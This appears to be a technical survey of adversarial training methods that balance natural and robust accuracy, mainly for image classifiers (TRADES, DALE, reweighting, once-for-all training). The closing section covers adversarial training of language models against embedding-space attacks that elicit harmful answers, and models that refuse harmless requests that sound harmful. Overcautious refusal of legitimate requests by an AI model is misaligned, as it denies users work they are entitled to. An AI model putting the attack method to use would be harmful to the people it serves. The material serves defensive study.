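The conflict may be concentrated in a minority of images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed 10,000 of the 50,000 images and measured robustness at 8/255 with a strong adaptive attack.

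| Training data | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
| All images, with softer labels for hard ones | 87.13% | 54.03% |

The hardest images improve natural accuracy and reduce robustness. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gives 77.60% natural accuracy, almost as much as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images gives 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Networks seem to memorise such images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest can reach 100% if they are in the training set, but is zero if they are not.

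To explain this, Lee and colleagues extend the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. They assume that hard images have no strong feature, only weak ones and a "memorisation feature" that is strong in training and weak on new data, and they prove that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy. The theorem adds little to the experiments, because the number of hard images affects its formulas only if the classifier has a nonzero constant term. The model treats the two classes symmetrically, so the natural value of that term is zero.

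The most useful result is in the last row of the table, where Lee and colleagues lower the target probability of the true class in proportion to an image's difficulty. Robust accuracy rises by 2.2 points with almost no change in natural accuracy. At least part of the harm therefore comes from training the network to make near-certain predictions on hard images, and a developer can avoid that part without discarding the images.

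### Asking for the wrong invariance

Another position is that the robust loss itself is at fault. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the true label probabilities $P(x)$, which can change gradually from one image to another. The usual robust loss compares the network's prediction $p_\theta$ at every perturbed input $x'$ with the probabilities at the original image. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares it with the probabilities at the perturbed input:

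$$\text{usual: } \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big), \qquad \text{SCORE: } \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.6, and a perturbed version is a cat with probability 0.8. A network that predicts both probabilities correctly has a SCORE of zero for this perturbation, but its robust loss under the usual definition is at least 0.10. Minimising the usual loss favours a network whose predictions vary less under perturbation than the true probabilities do.

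Nobody knows the true probabilities at perturbed inputs, so developers cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. SCORE then differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant $C$, which measures how much the true probabilities vary within a perturbation set. SCORE is also at least $C$ minus the usual loss. Reducing the usual loss helps at first, but once it falls below $C$, further reductions raise this lower limit, and SCORE tends to increase. In a one-dimensional simulation where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss fell to about that value. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for robust overfitting. In practice, they replace the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. Trained with one million generated images, their networks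 were among the best on RobustBench in 2022.

These results do not show that the new definition was responsible, since the squared difference also changes how much training emphasises badly misclassified images. If every image in a perturbation set has the same certain label, $C$ is zero and the two definitions agree. A vulnerable classifier can also count as robust under SCORE. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that predicts the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, yet the attacker reduces its accuracy below 1%. The definition is suitable only if the correct answer changes with the perturbation.

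Wang and colleagues make a related proposal in *Robust Alignment*. They accept that the predicted label should stay the same, but want the network's internal features to change in proportion to the perturbation. Halfway to the adversarial image, the features in every layer should have made half of their total change. Every linear classifier has this property, so it does not make a network robust by itself. The training method attacks two altered copies of an image, such as a cropped one and a flipped one. It then adds a loss term that penalises differences between the prediction on a blend of the attacked copies and the same blend of the predictions on the unattacked copies.

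Combined with smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary, this gave a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 83.69% natural accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. On the larger WRN-28-10, the method improved natural accuracy by 0.05 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8. These gains are much smaller than the four points or more that the larger network added to both measures.

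### What β means under each explanation

If the conflict lies in the data, β is a price, and the right price depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker perturbs a random share $q$ of inputs. The expected error is then

$$(1-q)\,R_{\text{nat}} + q\,R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + q\,R_{\text{bdy}},$$

so a developer who could weight the errors directly should set β to $q$. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, every classifier satisfies $R_{\text{nat}} + \tfrac{1}{20}R_{\text{bdy}} \ge \tfrac{1}{20}$. The developer should therefore rely on the strong feature if attacks affect more than about 5% of inputs, and on the weak features otherwise.

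If the network is too simple to be both accurate and robust, β determines how it divides its limited capacity between the two, so a value tuned on a small network may not suit a larger one.

When there are too few training images, many networks fit them well, and β also influences which of these training finds. A higher β therefore need not reduce natural accuracy. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues, raising β from 1 to 3 increased accuracy under PGD from 43.66% to 46.63% and natural accuracy from 84.96% to 85.55%, though the gain in natural accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. If this explanation is right, a developer should retune β whenever the training set grows.

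If the usual robust loss is wrong, a large β pushes predictions further from the true probabilities. With SCORE, the natural and robust terms have the same minimiser, so β would not matter given enough data and a flexible network. For losses based on a distance, Pang and colleagues prove that the TRADES loss is between 1 and $1 + 2\beta$ times the usual robust loss when β is at least 1, and they call the two objectives equivalent. At β = 6 the upper limit is 13 times the lower, so the two objectives could still favour quite different networks. The experiments on hard images and on those near the boundary suggest a different problem, which is that β gives robustness the same weight on every image, including those on which the network is unlikely to become robust whatever the weight.

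## Setting the weight: tuning, constraints and adaptive weights

A developer who trains with a weighted loss has to choose β, but cannot do so by minimising the training loss. The robust term is never negative, so the lowest achievable value of $L_{\text{nat}} + \beta L_{\text{rob}}$ never falls as β increases, and minimising over β as well would always give β = 0. Developers therefore train networks with different values of β and compare them on images held back from training, or replace the fixed β with a rule that sets the weight during training.

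### Tuning on validation data

Choosing β adds another optimisation problem on top of the existing two:

$$\max_\beta\; S(\theta_\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_\beta \in \arg\min_\theta \big[L_{\text{nat}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\big],$$

where $S$ is a score on the validation images and $L_{\text{rob}}$ already contains the attacker's search. The score has to combine natural and robust accuracy in some way. One option is the expected accuracy when attacks affect a known share of inputs. In the AutoAttack sweep by Ye and colleagues, which covered weights of 3, 6 and 9, this score favours β = 3 if attacks affect less than about 27% of inputs, β = 9 if they affect more than about 84%, and β = 6 in between.

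Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, instead search for the training settings that maximise robustness while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. They also found that no single configuration works well everywhere, because robustness depends on the settings in a complicated way.

The validation attack matters more here than in a one-off evaluation, because a search picks the highest measured score and so favours networks on which the attack fails. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer CIFAR-10 network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct guess. Its accuracy under PGD was 56%, compared with 5% for an ordinarily trained network, and its natural accuracy was only two or three points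 lower. Yet adversarial examples made on an ordinary network still fooled it. A search that relied on PGD would choose this network over many that are harder to attack. A developer can use PGD to discard poor candidates, but should compare the finalists with AutoAttack.

A sweep also takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) reports that one pass of TRADES through CIFAR-10 took 422 seconds with a ResNet-18, compared with 28 seconds for ordinary training. At 200 passes, each value of β takes about 23 hours, so a sweep over eight values with one random seed each takes almost eight days on the same hardware.

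β is also not the only setting to tune. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested 19,208 configurations, which took about 50,000 GPU hours. Using different settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training reduced the error by up to 80% on natural inputs and 43% on adversarial ones. They suggest training the candidates with a fast method first, because its results correlate strongly with those of slower methods. The candidates still need a strong test, because a network trained with a fast attack such as FGSM may resist little else.

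### From a limit to a multiplier

Robey and colleagues build the limit into training itself. They look for the most robust network whose natural loss is at most $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{nat}}(\theta) \le \rho.$$

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price $\nu \ge 0$, known as a multiplier:

$$\Lambda(\theta, \nu) = L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) + \nu\,\big[L_{\text{nat}}(\theta) - \rho\big].$$

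Consider the maximum of $\Lambda$ over $\nu \ge 0$. If $\theta$ breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and $\Lambda$ grows without bound as $\nu$ increases. If $\theta$ respects the limit, the maximum is $L_{\text{rob}}$, reached at $\nu = 0$. Minimising this maximum over $\theta$ therefore solves the original problem.

For a fixed $\nu$, the term $-\nu\rho$ does not depend on $\theta$. Dropping it and dividing by $\nu$ gives

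$$L_{\text{nat}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{\nu}\,L_{\text{rob}}(\theta),$$

which is the weighted objective with β = 1/ν. A developer who instead minimises the natural loss under a limit on the robust loss gets a multiplier equal to β.

The multiplier $\nu$ also measures how fast the robust loss falls as the limit on the natural loss is relaxed. In the linear regression example with ε = 0.5, a limit of 1.10 gives a robust loss of 1.79 and a multiplier of about 0.60, so β is about 1.7. Relaxing the limit by 0.01 lowers the robust loss by about 0.006. Above 1.23 the limit has no effect and $\nu$ is zero, because adversarial training alone already satisfies it. Below 1.00 no solution exists, and the multiplier would grow without bound.

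### Updating the multiplier during training

The method that Robey and colleagues propose, DALE, learns $\nu$ along with the network:

1. Start with $\nu = 0$.
2. For each batch, search for perturbations with PGD steps that include a little random noise.
3. Update $\theta$ with the gradient of the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the gradient of the natural loss.
4. Update the multiplier with a small step size $\eta_d$:

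$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \eta_d\,[L_{\text{nat}}(\theta) - \rho]\big).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ rises while the natural loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. In the run that Robey and colleagues plot, $\nu$ grew for several passes through the data until the network met the limit, then declined, which shifted the emphasis to robustness.

For CIFAR-10, DALE uses the KL divergence as the robust loss and cross-entropy as the natural loss, so it is close to TRADES with a weight that changes during training. The experiments also include a version with $\nu$ fixed. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

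| Method | β = 1/ν | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 10 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 | 5 | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 2 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed ν = 1 | 1 | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 0.5 | varies | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 0.7 | varies | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| Learned ν, ρ = 1.1 | varies | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| TRADES | 6 | 80.7% | 49.6% |

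Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's robustness depends on updating the multiplier, but the evidence for this is thin. A fixed ν of 0.2 beats the learned multiplier at ρ = 0.5 on both natural accuracy and robustness. At ρ = 0.7, the learned multiplier is 0.8 points more robust than the best fixed weight but 1.1 points less accurate on natural images, which looks like another point on the same trade-off curve. The learned multiplier reaches higher robustness at looser limits, but 0.1 was the smallest fixed ν they tried, and accuracy under PGD was still rising as ν fell, so a fixed ν of 0.05 might have done as well.

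The multiplier also explains little of DALE's large lead over TRADES in natural accuracy, since DALE has the same lead with a fixed weight equivalent to β = 5. The lead must come from the attack noise or other training settings. None of these networks was tested against AutoAttack.

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight only if its units mean something to the developer. Here $\rho$ is a cross-entropy, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives an upper bound on the natural error. For $\rho = 0.8$ that bound is above 100%, although the network's actual error was about 15%. In practice the developer has to sweep $\rho$ instead of $\beta$, and DALE adds a step size and a noise level to tune.

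Loosening the limit also did not always help. A ResNet-50 had 86.1% natural accuracy and 52.0% accuracy under PGD at ρ = 0.6, but only 80.4% and 49.9% at ρ = 1.1. A looser limit rules out fewer networks, so an exact solution could not have a higher robust loss than under the tighter limit. Either training did not find the best network at ρ = 1.1, or the network's lower training loss did not carry over to test images.

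### When a limit and a weighted sum agree

The original problem minimises the Lagrangian over $\theta$ against the worst $\nu$. DALE reverses the order and looks for the $\nu$ that maximises the Lagrangian's minimum over $\theta$. If both losses are convex in $\theta$ and some $\theta$ keeps the constrained loss strictly below its limit, both orders give the same optimal value, and every such limit corresponds to some weight.

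Updating $\nu$ this way can fail if the trade-off curve has a dent. In the earlier example of three hypothetical networks, a limit of 0.15 on the natural error selects network B, which no fixed weight does. When $\nu$ is above 2.33, network A minimises the Lagrangian. Its natural error of 0.05 is below the limit, so $\nu$ falls. When $\nu$ is below 2.33, network C minimises the Lagrangian. Its natural error of 0.20 exceeds the limit, so $\nu$ rises. The updates therefore switch between A and C, and the final network depends on when training stops.

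Robey and colleagues prove that the gap is small under certain conditions. The loss must be convex in the network's output, and for any two networks there must be a third whose output is close to a weighted average of theirs. Convexity then keeps the third network's natural and robust losses at most slightly above the same weighted averages of the first two networks' losses, which fills in any dent. The argument doesn't apply to classification errors, which are not convex, so a developer who sets a limit on accuracy can still miss network B.

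The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the Lagrangian. Even then, it guarantees only that one of the tied minimisers nearly meets the limit. Robey and colleagues argue further that fixed weights guarantee only the total loss on new data, not each part separately. But they assume that both training losses are close to their true values for every $\theta$, which includes any $\theta$ that a fixed weight produces. The advantage of the multiplier is that it can steer training towards the limit.

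### Weights for individual images

A single β treats all images alike. Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, weight the robust loss of each image separately, and let the weights be as unfavourable to the defender as a penalty allows. For $M$ images with robust losses $\ell_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\ell_i \;-\; r\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \log(M w_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i = 1.$$

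The penalty is the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. The inner maximum has an exact solution:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/r}}.$$

With losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 and $r = 1$, the weights are 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. With $r = 5$, they are 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The method approaches ordinary adversarial training as $r$ grows, and the weight concentrates on the most vulnerable image as $r$ approaches zero.

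The denominator covers the whole dataset, which a batch cannot supply. Sow and colleagues therefore keep a running average $u$ of $e^{\ell_i/r}$ and update the parameters with

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{u}\cdot\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} e^{\ell_i/r}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_i,$$

where $B$ is the batch. The gradient includes an implicit term like the one in Fast-BAT. This objective has no natural loss, so its weights decide which images need robustness most and do not replace β.

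Sow and colleagues compared their method on CIFAR-10 with two earlier ones that set the weights by rules of thumb. GAIRAT bases the weights on how many PGD steps it takes to cause an error, and MAIL bases them on the margins between class probabilities.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, weakest 30% of classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.10% | 49.29% | 28.35% | 45.22% |
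| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 37.45% | 41.10% |
| MAIL | 83.47% | 55.12% | 37.30% | 44.08% |
| Sow and colleagues | 82.91% | 57.65% | 40.13% | 45.58% |

The gain of 8.4 points under PGD shrinks to 0.4 under AutoAttack, a stronger test, under which GAIRAT and MAIL do worse than equal weights. The apparent improvement for the weakest classes is equally doubtful, because it was measured only with PGD. On other datasets, the best version of the method gained 2.9 points under AutoAttack on SVHN and 2.0 on STL-10, a set of higher-resolution photographs, but lost 0.1 on a dataset of traffic signs. The comparison did not include TRADES with a tuned β.

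Giving vulnerable images more weight also conflicts with the findings of Lee and colleagues, who made CIFAR-10 networks more robust by removing the hardest training images or softening their labels. If a network can only memorise such an image, a larger weight on it uses up capacity without improving robustness on new images.

### Solving for the weights at each step

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, combine four losses: the natural loss $L_0$, the loss under PGD, and the losses under two attacks that distort the image's geometry. One of these moves pixels locally, and the other rotates, shifts or scales the whole image. At each training step, a small quadratic programme chooses the weights $a_0, \dots, a_3$:

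$$\min_{a}\; \sum_{i,j} \mathbb E\big[(a_i L_i - a_j L_j)^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{3} a_i\,\mathbb E[L_i] = r, \quad \sum_{i=0}^{3} a_i = 1, \quad a_i \ge 0.$$

The objective pushes the weighted losses towards equality, so a loss that is twice as large tends to get half the weight. The developer sets $r$, and a higher value shifts weight from the natural loss to the robust ones. With only one robust loss, the constraints alone would determine its weight as $r/\mathbb E[L_1]$, which rises as training reduces the loss.

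Sun and colleagues compared this method with equal weights on CIFAR-10, training with a strong PGD attack of radius 16/255. Some of their robustness scores exceed natural accuracy, so the scores must cover only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Multiplying each score by natural accuracy gives the robust accuracies below, averaged over several attack strengths.

| Weights | Natural accuracy | PGD | Local distortion | Rotation and shift |
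|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 56.4% | 36.2% | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Adaptive, r = 3.5 | 82.6% | 44.4% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Adaptive, r = 4.0 | 71.7% | 45.4% | 58.1% | 42.8% |

Adaptive weights are far better than equal ones here because the strong PGD loss dominates an equal sum. However, equal weights are an arbitrary setting that Sun and colleagues did not tune, and a fixed combination with more weight on the natural loss might remove much of the difference. Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish adaptive weights from fixed ones either, since an exact minimiser for any fixed set of positive weights is also on the Pareto frontier.

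### Conflicting gradients and schedules

A gradient step on a weighted sum of losses can raise one of them when their gradients conflict. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor trade-offs of fixed weights to such conflicts and report that the conflicts grow with the attack radius. Their method sets the weight according to the conflict between the natural and adversarial gradients, and they report better trade-offs in training from scratch and in fine-tuning.

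Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, give an explicit rule for two other losses, the loss under an attack and the verified loss from interval bounds. Let $g_a$ and $g_v$ be their gradients. If $g_a \cdot g_v > 0$, the update follows the direction halfway between them, which lowers both losses. Otherwise, one loss takes priority. If it is the attack loss, the update uses

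$$g = g_a - \frac{g_a \cdot g_v}{\|g_v\|^2}\, g_v,$$

which is the part of $g_a$ perpendicular to $g_v$. Suppose $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_v = (-3, 1)$. Their plain sum is (−2, 1), and a step against it raises the attack loss. The rule gives (0.1, 0.3) instead, which lowers the attack loss and leaves the verified loss unchanged to a first approximation. This amounts to a weight of 0.3 on the verified loss for that step. Fan and Li compute the weights from averages of past gradients, because weights based on the current batch would bias the update.

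Fan and Li decide which loss takes priority using FOSC, which measures how far the attack is from a local maximum. Li and colleagues used the same quantity to detect masking in TRADES. The attack loss takes priority when FOSC is below a threshold, and the verified loss does otherwise. The threshold falls steadily to zero, so training concentrates first on the attack loss and later on the verified loss.

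The rule reduced verified error by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with fixed equal weights. Its advantage was much smaller over CROWN-IBP, an earlier method that mixes the natural and verified losses on a hand-designed schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP's largest network had a verified error of 66.94% and a natural error of 54.02%, against 66.57% and 52.86% for Fan and Li's. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was better on both measures, although a tighter verifier helped it there. De Palma and colleagues later obtained strong results with a mixing coefficient held constant throughout training, so a schedule is not essential.

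Rules based on gradient conflict also don't account for the developer's preference. When two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the update above is zero and training stops. This can happen anywhere along the trade-off curve, so the final balance depends on the starting point and the priority rule. A developer who needs a particular balance still has to set a weight or a limit.

### One network for the whole curve

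Another way to avoid choosing β before training is to make the weight an input to the network. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, write the loss as $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{nat}} + \lambda L_{\text{rob}}$, so λ corresponds to β = λ/(1 − λ), and train as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images, and for each image draw λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Turn each λ into a vector of 128 numbers and feed it to small additional networks. For each internal feature $h_c$, these produce a scale $s_c(\lambda)$ and a shift $b_c(\lambda)$, and the network continues with $s_c(\lambda)\,h_c + b_c(\lambda)$.
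3. Run PGD against the network at the chosen λ.
4. Update all the parameters with the loss for that λ.

After training, the user can change the balance between natural and robust accuracy by setting λ, without retraining. On SVHN, one network ranged from 94.43% natural accuracy and 62.16% accuracy under seven-step PGD to 97.07% and 37.32%. Its trade-off curve was close to that of networks trained separately for each λ, and sometimes slightly better. It also worked at values of λ not used in training.

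The method needs separate batch normalisation for λ = 0, because features from purely natural training have very different averages and spreads. With shared normalisation, changing λ from 1 to 0.1 had little effect on the SVHN network. Its accuracy under PGD stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and its natural accuracy never reached 94%.

The main gain over a tuned fixed weight is less computation, since one training run replaces a sweep. The extra layers add only about 1.7% to the number of operations in a ResNet-34. Kundu and Pedram (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, remove those layers and add noise, scaled to the desired balance, to the network's weights. This reduced training time by a factor of up to 1.43. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) argues that both designs still need more computation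 and storage than an ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues tested robustness only with gradient-based attacks, so they did not rule out that some settings of λ hide gradients. They suggest that a self-driving system could raise λ in threatening surroundings. That helps only if the system notices the threat, and an attacker who can choose when to attack will do so while λ is low.

### Language models

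Adversarial training of language models uses a similar sum, but its two terms concern different inputs. One teaches the model to refuse harmful requests even under attack, and the other preserves its usefulness on ordinary requests. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) use this structure in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Their attack perturbs the vectors that represent the words of a request, which takes far less computation than searching over actual wordings. In simplified form, the objective is

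$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{use}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x + \delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x + \delta^*)\big],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request and $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. The attacker's objective covers only part of the defender's loss, so the problem is bi-level and not simply min-max. The last term also has no lower limit. Without a cut-off, training could keep reducing it long after the model had stopped giving the answer.

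A model that refuses every request does very well on the safety term, much as a constant classifier does on the robust term of TRADES. The usefulness term is meant to prevent this, but it only penalises refusals of the kinds of request in its data. If the data contain few harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, the model can refuse them with almost no increase in $L_{\text{use}}$. Lowering β is a crude remedy because it also weakens the defence against harmful requests. Adding borderline harmless requests to the usefulness data addresses the problem directly. A developer can also limit the refusal rate for such requests and adjust β to meet that limit, as DALE does with the natural loss.

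The right weight depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and always comes with an attack, and that raising β lowers the attack's success rate from 10% to 5% but raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 2% to 5%. Per 1,000 requests, the higher β prevents 0.05 harmful answers and causes about 30 more needless refusals, or roughly 600 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be acceptable if the answer could help someone build a weapon, but not if it is only rude.
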